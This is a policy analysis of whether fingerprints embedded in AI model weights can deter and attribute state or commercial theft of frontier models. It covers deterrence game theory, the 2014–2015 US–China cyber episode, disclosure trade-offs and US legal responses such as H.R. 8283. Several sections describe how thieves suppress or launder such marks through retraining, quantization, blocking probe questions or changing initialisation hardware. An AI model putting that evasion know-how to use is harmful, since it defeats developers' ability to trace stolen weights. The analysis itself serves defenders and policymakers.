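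A victim that is unsure which kind it faces has to compare the expected results of blame and silence. Let $v$ be the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, $b$ the benefit of blaming a vulnerable attacker, $c$ the cost of blaming one that is not, and $n$ the cost of staying silent. Blame is the better choice if

$$v\,b - (1 - v)\,c > -n, \quad\text{or}\quad v > \frac{c - n}{b + c}$$

With $b = 6$, $c = 10$ and $n = 2$, the victim should speak up only if it thinks the attacker is more than 50% likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises $n$, the penalty for staying silent, to 6, the threshold drops to 25%.

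A fingerprint could make it harder for a government to stay silent about a theft. Once a developer has shown that a model on public sale is its own, a government that does nothing looks helpless. A match found by a spy inside a foreign agency doesn't create this pressure, because the public doesn't know about it.

A victim can have good reason to stay silent even when it knows for certain who attacked it. Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Syria did not at first admit the attack had happened. Edwards and colleagues argue that Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to retaliate, and would have embarrassed itself by accusing Israel and then doing nothing. They suggest that Chinese industrial espionage against American companies may have been a similar case.

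As in the condition for deterrence, a vulnerable attacker that thinks the victim is unsure will hold back if $k \times L > G$, where $k$ is its estimate of the chance that the victim actually knows enough to blame it effectively. An attacker that isn't vulnerable has nothing to lose, so it always attacks. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely gains from improving its ability to attribute attacks, and should try to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss instead.

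That conclusion seems too strong. If a victim can convince a vulnerable attacker that the victim's attribution has improved, $k$ rises, and in the same model a large enough rise prevents the attack. A well-known fingerprint might have this effect on a state whose AI companies depend on foreign customers, but it would do little against a state already under heavy sanctions.

### How detecting more thefts can weaken deterrence

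Game theory also gives a reason to worry about fingerprints that reveal a theft but not the thief. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers. The defender has imperfect evidence about whether an attack occurred and who did it, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty. If one state starts attacking more often, the defender suspects it more after each incident and the others less, so the others can attack more safely.

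In one example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli ones and correctly identifies the rest. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, Israel is responsible 76% of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

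Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes all of them for Saudi attacks. At the old rates of attack, only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the share of Israeli-looking attacks that are Israeli falls from 76% to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

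Baliga and colleagues prove that better detection always strengthens deterrence if detecting an attack and identifying the attacker are independent, so that the newly detected attacks are no harder to attribute than the others. Better detection can weaken deterrence when the newly detected attacks are especially hard to attribute.

Thefts discovered only through a fingerprint may well be of that kind. The company's alarms missed them, so the thief was probably careful and left few clues, and an anonymous upload would not add any.

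However, a match that doesn't identify the thief need not weaken deterrence. The problem in the example comes from mixing new detections with old ones. If investigators treat "our model, thief unknown" as a separate category, their evidence in other cases is as strong as before, and governments can keep punishing the culprits in those cases. Under the general condition that Baliga and colleagues prove, adding this category cannot increase attacks, but it won't reduce them if no government will act on a match alone.

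Suppose a government has traced 20 thefts to state X from the hacking tools and servers used, and is right about 16 of them, or 80%. Fingerprints then reveal ten more thefts. Under pressure to name someone, investigators blame X for all ten on weak clues and are right about four. The share of all 30 accusations that are correct falls to 67%. If the government requires 75% certainty to punish X and can't tell the strong cases from the weak ones, it will stop punishing X altogether. If it keeps the ten weak cases separate, it can still act on the original 20.

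Even governments with good investigators get the culprit wrong. Nye recounts that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang as responsible. Edwards and colleagues still listed Russia as responsible in 2017.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* also shows that a new way to prove guilt can weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain piece of code. Finding that code in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence makes investigators doubt other evidence that used to be enough. In the paper's example, this raises the chance of a North Korean attack from 25% to 33%. A fingerprint could create the same problem. If officials expect a match in every real theft, they may not believe a spy's report that a foreign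 agency is running a stolen model unless there is a match. The state best able to hide or launder its copy would benefit the most.

Baliga and colleagues find that giving a government a more damaging way to retaliate always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. A government that isn't quite sure who was responsible may choose the milder option when it would otherwise have used the harsher one. Fingerprinting could have this effect by making it easier to announce publicly that a model is stolen, since a government might then settle for the announcement.

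Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, advise governments to retaliate firmly when the evidence is good and to accept that they cannot respond to every attack. In the earlier paper, they also find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should get tougher mainly on the attackers it is best able to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. For model theft, those are probably states whose companies want to sell AI abroad. Concentrating on the attacker most often suspected also encourages others to imitate it. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

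### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 agreement

The best-known test of whether accusations can restrain a state's commercial hacking began in May 2014, when the United States indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army for hacking to steal intellectual property. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, which made the indictment look counterproductive. In the summer of 2015, the United States threatened further sanctions. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that their government would not hack to steal intellectual property for economic gain, or knowingly help others to do so.

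Nye credits the change to the embarrassment of the indictment combined with the threat of sanctions. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial espionage from other spying, so accepting the distinction was a large concession. Nye is more cautious about whether China's behaviour changed along with its official position, writing only that it "perhaps" did.

In December 2015, the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese cybertheft had waned after the indictments, according to a headline that Edwards and colleagues cite. The *Financial Times* reported a decline in April 2016, and in June the *Post* cited a security firm that had seen a steep drop. But a security firm can count only the intrusions it finds, so the drop might mean that hackers broke in less often, hid better, or moved on to targets the firm wasn't watching.

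The cause is just as hard to establish. The indictment, the threat of sanctions and the agreement came within about 16 months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. China may also have had its own reasons. Nye observes that in 2015 the Communist Party seemed to be thinking about how to manage the competing interests of its military hackers and its economic officials. Edwards and colleagues suggest the decline might show that China was vulnerable to exposure, but they also describe the indictment as perhaps the best option available even if it had little effect on the officers or their government.

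Nye and Edwards wrote less than two years after the agreement, too early to judge how long any change would last. Nye reports that sceptics already pointed to continuing thefts by some people in China, while optimists valued a clear promise to hold China to. By 2026, Just Security argued that Chinese laboratories could copy American models at "near-zero expected cost" and called for staged sanctions. Its complaint doesn't prove that China broke its promise, because it concerns query distillation by companies, and the agreement covered theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports. But it suggests that the events of 2014 and 2015 left Chinese AI companies with little fear of the consequences of copying.

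In the 2014 case, American prosecutors named five individual officers, whom a fingerprint in a stolen file could not have identified. Just Security notes that indictments of people in China are hard to enforce. The officers therefore faced little threat themselves, and much of the pressure on China came from embarrassment and the prospect of sanctions.

Timing weakened another attempt at deterrence. In September 2016, President Obama warned President Putin about Russian interference in the American election, and the United States sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration said deterrence had worked. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main aims. An accusation based on a fingerprint match would have the same weakness if the match came late.

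Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, wrote that academia had "hardly helped" governments decide when an accusation is worthwhile, and proposed a framework for the decision. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’*, argues that knowing who carried out an attack is not enough to deter attacks, and that the time and knowledge needed for a full analysis discourage states from relying on punishment. Neither argument measures how the accused behave afterwards.

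A public accusation can also hurt the country that makes it. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a study with American and Chinese authors, warns that the two countries' different views of public attribution are increasingly damaging their relations. A government that expects such damage will need a stronger reason to accuse anyone, and a thief can take that reluctance into account.

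### Spying for the state and stealing for a company

States tolerate a good deal of espionage because they all do it. Edwards and colleagues call the United States "surprisingly restrained" in its response to China's theft of personal data on 21.5 million federal employees. The data had obvious intelligence value, and a harsh punishment would have been awkward for a country that also spies on foreign governments. If China's intelligence service stole an American model to help its analysts, China could defend the theft on similar grounds.

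The United States has long said that it spies for political and military purposes but does not steal secrets to help its companies compete, and China agreed to that distinction in 2015. Under that agreement, a state that stole weights and gave them to a national AI company would be breaking a promise. Other governments might also be more willing to support a response, because their own companies could be targeted next.

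Nye describes two further ways to discourage attacks, and both work better against commercial theft. Norms work by damaging the reputation of a state that others see breaking them, which requires at least some attribution. Entanglement restrains a state that would damage its own interests by attacking, even if nobody retaliates. In 2009, for example, the Chinese military urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank warned that this would hurt China too, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese AI company has a similar interest in avoiding a scandal over stolen weights if it has customers abroad, but an intelligence agency doesn't because it has no customers.

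Developers are also most likely to get a chance to check for a fingerprint when a stolen model is used commercially. A match that connects a state's theft to a company's product helps show that the theft served a commercial purpose. That possibility gives a government that wants to stay within the rules, or appear to, some reason to keep the model away from its companies.

But the same weights can serve both security and commercial purposes. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models and describes a national policy of putting commercial technology to military use. A state could justify a theft on security grounds, use the model in secret, and let a favoured company distil it later.

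Governments might respond much more harshly to the theft of a frontier model for intelligence work than to ordinary spying, such as the theft of personnel files, because the thief can use the model to write malicious code or speed up weapons research for as long as it keeps the model running. No such theft has been publicly confirmed, so a state considering one has to guess how the victim would react. The restraint governments showed after earlier thefts of secrets gives it reason to expect a mild response.

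## Can a fingerprint deter if its design must stay secret?

A state considering a theft also has to guess whether the model carries a fingerprint. If the developer has said nothing, the state may assume there isn't one and go ahead. But an explanation detailed enough to convince the state may also show how to remove the fingerprint.

*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published weights of six Chinese models. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. A model starts from random numbers, which standard training software arranges differently on different chips, and some of those numbers survive training. On a Blackwell chip, DePue regenerated 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values almost exactly.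 He could not reproduce them on an older Nvidia chip. The trace shows which kind of chip DeepSeek used to generate the starting values, but not which chips it used for the rest of the training.

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026) quoted an American official who expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from its next model. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April with this trace still in them, perhaps because nobody there knew about it. But an unknown trace can't deter anyone from using the chips. DePue published the method and code in November, so a company that wants to hide its use of the chips can now generate its starting values on other hardware.

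### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptography's standard answer to this problem dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole system. For a fingerprint, the design is the method of making and checking it, and the key is whatever the developer chose at random, such as the secret questions or the order of the training texts.

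An army can replace a lost cipher key, but a developer can't put a new fingerprint into a copy of the model that a thief already holds.

Russinovich and colleagues designed Chain & Hash with this principle in mind. They assume that the thief fully understands the method and may have several marked models to compare. To hide the secret questions, they also train the model to respond normally to similar ones. If a secret question concerns Jupiter's weather, for example, the model should still answer an ordinary question about Jupiter's atmosphere normally, so that a thief who happens on the right topic sees nothing odd.

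Chain & Hash was designed to withstand a well-informed thief, but Nasery and colleagues suppressed nearly all of its marks without knowing the keys. Tang and colleagues' white-box fingerprint comes closer to meeting the principle, since it withstood a simulated thief who lacked only the private test texts. The training-order test may also meet it, though its designers didn't try it against a thief trying to evade it.

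### Four things a developer can reveal

A developer doesn't have to choose between complete secrecy and complete openness.

| What the developer reveals | Why a thief might believe in the mark | How it helps the thief |
|---|---|---|
| That its models carry marks | The developer's word | Warns the thief to launder the model |
| How the method works | Outsiders can judge whether it is sound | Lets the thief practise removing such marks |
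| Test results | They show how much retraining the marks survive | Suggests how much retraining would be enough |
| The keys | Anyone can check the marks | Lets the thief block those marks or train them away |

The developer could also give the keys and a copy of the model to an independent tester, who would confirm that the marks exist, try to remove them, and publish only the share that survived. A potential thief would then have independent evidence without learning the questions or the method. The tester would need tight security, because its copy of the weights could also be stolen.

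European rules for labelling AI-generated content already use a mixture of this kind. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lets companies restrict detectors for watermarks in ordinary text to verified experts, such as regulators and fact-checkers, because the results can mislead. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. Companies must also protect a detector if uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. Weight fingerprints face the same danger, because a thief with unlimited use of a detector could keep retraining a stolen model until the detector no longer recognised it.

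### What secret weapons suggest about fingerprints

Armed forces face a similar choice with capabilities that work only while the enemy doesn't understand them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal such a capability if it can be duplicated and the adversary may struggle to counter it. Most earlier scholars saw little reason for states to reveal these capabilities. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains the difference by noting that secrecy in a crisis protects an advantage the military may need at once, while in a long peacetime rivalry, impressing opponents and allies may be worth more. Protecting weights is closer to the long rivalry, since a developer must deter theft of one model after another.

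*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes cases of both concealing and revealing an intelligence capability. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

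By the same reasoning, a developer should keep a mark secret if a thief can defeat it with a simple filter, and publicise it if removing it would take months of retraining. A developer with several kinds of fingerprint can also reveal one and keep the rest secret.

A developer could show that its fingerprint works without revealing how. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details about how. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. The closest equivalent for a fingerprint is to publish an independent tester's results without the method. Those results would be less convincing than an aircraft, because outsiders would have to trust the tester.

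Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can provoke rivals into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand. A commercial copier who knows that a model is marked, but not how, might distil it into a new model when a cheap filter would have been enough.

### When a bluff deters as well as a real mark

Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak observing that Soviet warships looked more formidable than better American ships because the Soviet weapons were crowded on deck, while the American missiles sat inside the hull. A developer might likewise look better protected than it is by announcing fingerprints that it never made.

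Let $m$ be the thief's estimate of the chance that a model carries a mark, and $s$ the chance that such a mark would survive laundering. Let $D$ be the penalty the thief would expect if a working mark remained, after allowing for the chance that the copy never surfaces, that investigators can't identify the thief, or that nobody responds. The thief holds back if

$$m \times s \times D > G$$

where $G$ is the gain from the theft. This condition depends on what the thief believes, so a bluff deters as well as a real mark if the thief can't tell them apart.

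Suppose ten developers announce marks. A commercial copier expects to gain $100 million from a theft, estimates $D$ at $400 million, and gives any real mark a 50% chance of surviving. The copier knows how many of the ten are telling the truth, but not which ones.

| Honest developers out of ten | Belief that a given model is marked | Expected penalty | The copier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $200 million | Holds back |
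| 8 | 80% | $160 million | Holds back |
| 6 | 60% | $120 million | Holds back |
| 4 | 40% | $80 million | Steals |
| 2 | 20% | $40 million | Steals |

If six developers really mark their models, the four that bluff get the same protection without doing so, which gives each developer a reason to leave the marking to others. With only five real marks, the copier breaks even. With four, theft becomes profitable, even from the developers that marked their models. But a real mark, unlike a bluff, may help identify the copy if deterrence fails.

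Credibility can decline even if no developer admits to bluffing. Suppose six of the ten developers really mark their models, and every developer announces any match it finds. One developer recognises a stolen copy of its model from other evidence but reports no match. A real mark would have had a 50% chance of surviving, so the probability that this developer marks its models falls from 60% to 43%. A second such case involving the same developer lowers it to 27%.

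An honest developer can set itself apart by proving that its mark exists, which raises $m$ to 1. If the proof requires publishing the method, however, $s$ falls. Publishing strengthens deterrence only if

$$\frac{s_{\text{public}}}{s_{\text{secret}}} > m$$

where $m$ is the thief's belief before publication. For LLMPrint, the recognition rates that Hu and colleagues measured were 96.7% against a thief with only a general idea of the method and 16.7% against one who knew its settings, a ratio of 0.17. If those figures held for a stolen frontier model, publishing would help only if the thief had previously put the chance that the developer used LLMPrint below 17%.

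If the thief had put $m$ at 10%, publication would raise $m \times s$ from about 9.7% to 16.7% and so strengthen deterrence. But it would weaken attribution, because the developer's chance of recognising a copy stolen by an undeterred thief would fall from 96.7% to 16.7%.

### How checking a mark uses it up

To run a black-box check, a developer has to send its secret questions, or keys, to the suspect's servers, where the operator can record them. If the developer then publishes the questions to prove the match, every other holder of a stolen copy can block them too. In their work on Perinucleus, Nasery and colleagues advise developers to assume, as a worst case, that a fingerprint becomes public and useless after one test.

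In Chain & Hash, each hash covers all ten questions, so a developer can't prove two matches without also revealing the other eight. Another public proof then requires ten new questions.

Perinucleus can supply many more. For each secret question, the developer picks the answer at random from $k$ unlikely but sensible candidates. If a test asks $n$ questions and requires $h$ matches, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most

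$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{n}\left(h - \frac{n}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

Nasery and colleagues used three candidates and put 24,576 marks into one model. To keep this limit below one in a million, the developer needs 16 questions if every answer must match, so the marks would last for 1,536 tests. If the developer expects the thief to have damaged many of the marks and requires only half the answers to match, it needs about 250 questions, and the marks would last for 98 tests. These figures are cautious because the formula allows for a one-in-three chance that an unrelated model gives each answer, while Nasery and colleagues measured an average chance of 1.4%.

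But all these fingerprints are of the same kind, and the later attack on Perinucleus worked without knowledge of the secret questions. A developer therefore needs different fingerprinting methods as well as many keys.

A developer could also show that a method works without using up any of the keys in its valuable models. For example, it could mark a smaller model with separate keys, release it, and offer a prize to anyone who removed the marks without ruining the model. If nobody claimed the prize, thieves would have more reason to believe that the method works. But they could also use the smaller model to practice removing marks, so this test suits a method that the developer already expects to survive publication.

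After finding a match, the developer could ask a trusted third party to confirm it privately. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It would start from a dated commitment, like those that guard against invented matches, and prove that enough of the suspect's replies agreed with it. A court may or may not accept such a proof.

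Neither option hides the questions from the operator whose model answered them. The developer could mix 16 secret questions with several thousand ordinary ones, so the operator wouldn't know which to block. If investigators have the weights, they can run the test on their own machines, where the thief can't see the questions.

### What developers have said about marking weights

Frontier developers have said very little in public about marking their weights. The clearest statement appears to be from Mistral's Arthur Mensch, who called the leaked miqu model "watermarked" without explaining what kind of watermark he meant, as VentureBeat reported in January 2024. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that Mistral had shared a quantized version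 with its partners. Without details or test results, outsiders couldn't tell whether the watermark still worked.

Other companies may mark their weights without disclosing it. A thief considering stealing one of their models has little evidence for estimating $m$.

Companies have been more open about marking what their models write. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that Anthropic was adding watermarks to Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that heavy rewriting might make them undetectable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the marks but doesn't explain the method. Anthropic limits its detector to groups such as regulators, researchers, and some businesses that have to check their own output.

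Stolen weights probably wouldn't include these marks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark works purely at the sampling layer, meaning that software adds it while choosing tokens. The marks that Xu, Robey and colleagues designed against distillation are also added at this stage. Anthropic's own account fits this. The company says it has added marks to models it released much earlier, such as Claude Opus 3, and warns that on several models the marks may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how tokens are chosen. InfoQ also reports that the watermark contains nothing that identifies the customer, so it couldn't serve as a per-copy mark.

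Google has been more open about its method. InfoQ reports that the company has released code for its text watermarking, so outsiders can study the design, as Kerckhoffs recommended.

According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the European code, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. This was meant to help companies that build on these models label their output. Anyone can download the models for free, so nobody needs to steal them. The final code encourages developers to add watermarks "at the model level", but it uses "model watermarking" to mean marks that the system adds while generating content.

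## What proof would an indictment, a sanction or a public accusation need?

A developer can sue a company that sells its stolen model if a court can reach that company, but the developer needs its government's help against a foreign intelligence service. The American government could bring criminal charges, impose sanctions or publicly accuse the foreign state. These actions require very different evidence, and only a criminal trial gives the accused a full chance to challenge it.

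| Response | Who decides | Evidence needed | What the accused sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | A grand jury, at a prosecutor's request | Probable cause | The written charges | Usually an arrest warrant |
| Conviction | Usually a trial jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The evidence, and how the experts reached their opinions | Prison or a fine |
| Asset freeze under emergency powers | The president, or officials acting for the president | Reason to believe the target meets the criteria | Usually only the unclassified part of the case | Frozen assets and a ban on dealing with Americans |
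| Export Entity List | A committee of officials from several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | A short public notice | Suppliers need a licence to send it American goods or technology |
| Public accusation | The government | No binding standard | Whatever the government publishes | Embarrassment and diplomatic pressure |

### Charging someone with stealing weights

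The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences that fit weight theft. Economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison, means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Theft of trade secrets covers ordinary commercial cases and carries up to 10 years. Both offences also apply to anyone who buys or possesses a trade secret knowing it was stolen, so prosecutors don't always have to find the person who copied the file.

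A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Unpublished frontier weights should qualify. The law doesn't require unbeatable security, so the weights could still qualify even if a defence lawyer pointed out that security reviewers had warned the company about state hackers.

To indict someone, prosecutors present evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must find probable cause. The grand jury hears no defence case, and an investigator can summarise what the developer's engineers found. A fingerprint match would help show that a company or person had the trade secret. Prosecutors would still need other evidence that the accused knew it was stolen and, for economic espionage, that they knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. A match plus access logs leading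 to a named hacker would probably be enough for an indictment. If the model came from an anonymous upload, a match alone would not identify anyone to charge.

At trial, prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. They must also give the defence the results of relevant tests and the basis for their experts' opinions. Before an expert can tell the jury about a match, the judge must find it more likely than not that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it properly. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1993, judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether they generally accept it.

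General acceptance may be the hardest of these points for fingerprinting to establish, because researchers still disagree about which methods work. The defence could check the assumptions behind Russinovich and colleagues' false-match rate for Chain & Hash by asking dozens of unrelated models its fingerprint questions. It would also want to know how many models the developer had tested before finding a match, and whether the developer had fixed the threshold in advance.

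Thieves can easily suppress fingerprints, so a developer will often miss a stolen copy. This matters less in court, because it doesn't make the remaining matches less reliable. Jurors mainly need to know how often a model that wasn't stolen would match.

The defence would need the secret questions to check the result. A judge can let only the defence's lawyers and experts see them and can seal parts of the record, since the Economic Espionage Act requires courts to protect trade secrets during a case. The developer would still have to trust several outsiders with the questions, and it might prefer to use a set it was ready to retire.

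Classified evidence raises a harder problem. If an American spy asked the questions inside a foreign agency, revealing when and how the spy got the answers could expose the spy. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace secret material with a summary or an agreed statement of facts, provided the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. If the judge rejects the replacement and the government refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charges. A match from a public service avoids this problem because any customer could have obtained the same answers.

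### Why charges against people abroad rarely reach trial

American federal courts can't begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. None of the five Chinese officers indicted in 2014 appears to have stood trial. In cases like theirs, the evidence only has to satisfy a grand jury, and no defence expert examines it.

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is an exception. He tried to obtain aviation secrets from an American engineer. Police arrested him in 2018 after he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Prosecutors could show the jury his messages to the engineer, which tied him personally to the plot. A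 fingerprint in a stolen model could not identify the person who stole it.

Where the conduct took place can also limit the available charges. The Economic Espionage Act covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone committed an act furthering the offence in the United States. Copying weights from a server in California clearly meets the second condition. A foreign company that bought the stolen weights from a foreign broker a year later could argue that its own offence took place entirely overseas.

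An indictment can be worth bringing even when a trial is unlikely. The people named risk arrest whenever they travel to a country that might extradite them. The government can also publish a detailed account that a grand jury has endorsed, which is more persuasive than an official's bare statement.

### Sanctions that already exist

Sanctions don't require the government to catch anyone or to convince a jury. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze foreigners' assets after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking in a 2015 executive order, and later presidents have renewed it. The order lets officials sanction people who steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, if the theft poses a significant threat to the country's security or economy.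 They can also sanction a foreign company that uses such secrets commercially, knowing that hackers stole them.

A fingerprint suits that second power well because officials don't have to decide whether a company selling access to a model with the developer's mark hired the hackers or bought the file later. They still need reason to believe that the company knew where the file came from. The company can challenge the decision in court, but judges usually defer to the government on national security, and officials can show classified evidence to the judge alone.

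The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 doesn't require a declared emergency. It covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must report their names to Congress and impose sanctions, unless waiving the sanctions would serve the national interest. A company faces at least five measures, such as asset freezes and restrictions on loans and exports. "Knowingly" also covers people who should have known, so a company that bought an unlabelled frontier model from a stranger would find it hard to argue that it didn't know the model was stolen.

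The export Entity List requires even less proof. Officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A well-documented fingerprint match could be one of those facts. Once an organisation is on the list, suppliers need a licence to send it American goods or technology. This would hurt an AI company that relied on American equipment, but it would hurt a Chinese company less because the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. It might hardly affect an intelligence agency.

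In the earlier example with invented numbers, a match left a 50% chance that state X had stolen the weights. Tracing the theft to a server that X's hackers had used before would raise that chance to about 95%. This assumes that investigators would be equally unlikely to find such a link whether X had downloaded the file or bought it. Officials could reasonably impose sanctions on that basis. A jury might see the remaining 5% as reasonable doubt, and prosecutors would still have to show which person was responsible.

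*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends considering both the Entity List and the 2022 Act against companies that distil American models. It criticises a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 for promising to hold such companies accountable without naming the powers the government would use. IAPS also wants export officials to consider whether foreign distillers could use American chips, including chips they rent in other countries. The same scrutiny could hinder a weight thief, who needs chips to run the stolen model or retrain it to remove the fingerprint.

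### What the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would create a procedure for identifying foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and the suppliers of false accounts that help them. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026.

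The bill defines such an attack as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to copy, train or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials can infer the purpose from circumstances such as a large volume of queries, coordinated use of several accounts, or queries that coincide with the development of another model.

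Those clues come mostly from the developer's account records. The list allows other evidence, so officials could also consider a mark that had passed from the answers of the developer's model into the suspect model. Such a mark would help show that someone had trained the suspect model on those answers, but not who had opened the accounts or whether they had lied about their location.

The bill sets several deadlines, counted from the day it becomes law:

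| Deadline | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| 180 days | Identify attackers, account suppliers and any government agencies that gave them material assistance |
| 210 days | Report to Congress, and publish guidance on detecting, preventing and responding to attacks |
| 210 days | Vote on adding certain attackers and account suppliers to the Entity List |
| Each year for three years | Update the report to Congress |

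The assessment must also compare the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting extraction, and an official evaluation of fingerprints would fit naturally there.

Read literally, the bill could limit the compulsory vote to about one month of attacks. The committee that manages the Entity List decides by majority, but the vote covers organisations identified through monitoring of new attacks, which begins once officials have finished the first assessment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, they would finish the assessment on 30 June and the committee would have to vote by 30 July. The committee could still use its existing powers against anyone identified earlier.

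The bill would also create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would add people and organisations they found had conducted or directed attacks in the past year, and publish the list for up to five years. The president could choose to freeze the assets of organisations identified as attackers or account suppliers. The bill sets no standard of proof for listing someone, and it gives a listed company no specific procedure for contesting the decision.

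Officials could not publish a developer's confidential information without its permission. This would protect secret questions, but it might leave an accused company with little evidence to respond to. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concern that the list would rely too heavily on what AI companies disclose. It also reports a proposal that Congress require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. For a fingerprint, the summary could give the number of questions and matches, the false-match rate and the name of an independent tester, without revealing the questions.

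何 also reports criticism of the bill's reliance on terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, so that it would still cover a company running hundreds of fake accounts but not a researcher who broke one clause of a contract.

### Whether the bill covers stolen weights

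The bill's opening statement of principles lists model weights among the things that foreign organisations acquire through extraction attacks. But the definition that officials would have to apply refers to "such querying". Someone who breaks into a server and copies the weights hasn't queried the model, so the definition probably excludes them.

It also requires the attacker to be working on another AI model. An intelligence agency that used stolen weights only for hacking might not meet that condition either. An agency that distilled the stolen copy into a new model arguably fits the wording, because it would be making unauthorised queries to one model in order to train another. But the sponsors seem to have had models offered as public services in mind.

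The bill may not cover unreleased models, although those are the ones a state would most like to steal. A model counts as "closed-source" only if its owner provides access through an interface for customers or other software, under terms of service or a contract. The bill also covers only foreign attackers and American owners, so it wouldn't apply to an American employee who leaked weights or to the theft of a Mistral model.

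None of IAPS's proposed amendments would extend the definition to copied weights. One would make the 2022 Act's sanctions easier to use by treating organisations identified under the bill as having taken part in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. Distillation cases need this provision because the developer sells the model's answers to customers, which makes the answers harder to call secret. Stolen weights fit the existing law much better, so a weight thief left out of H.R. 8283 would mainly escape its public list and deadlines.

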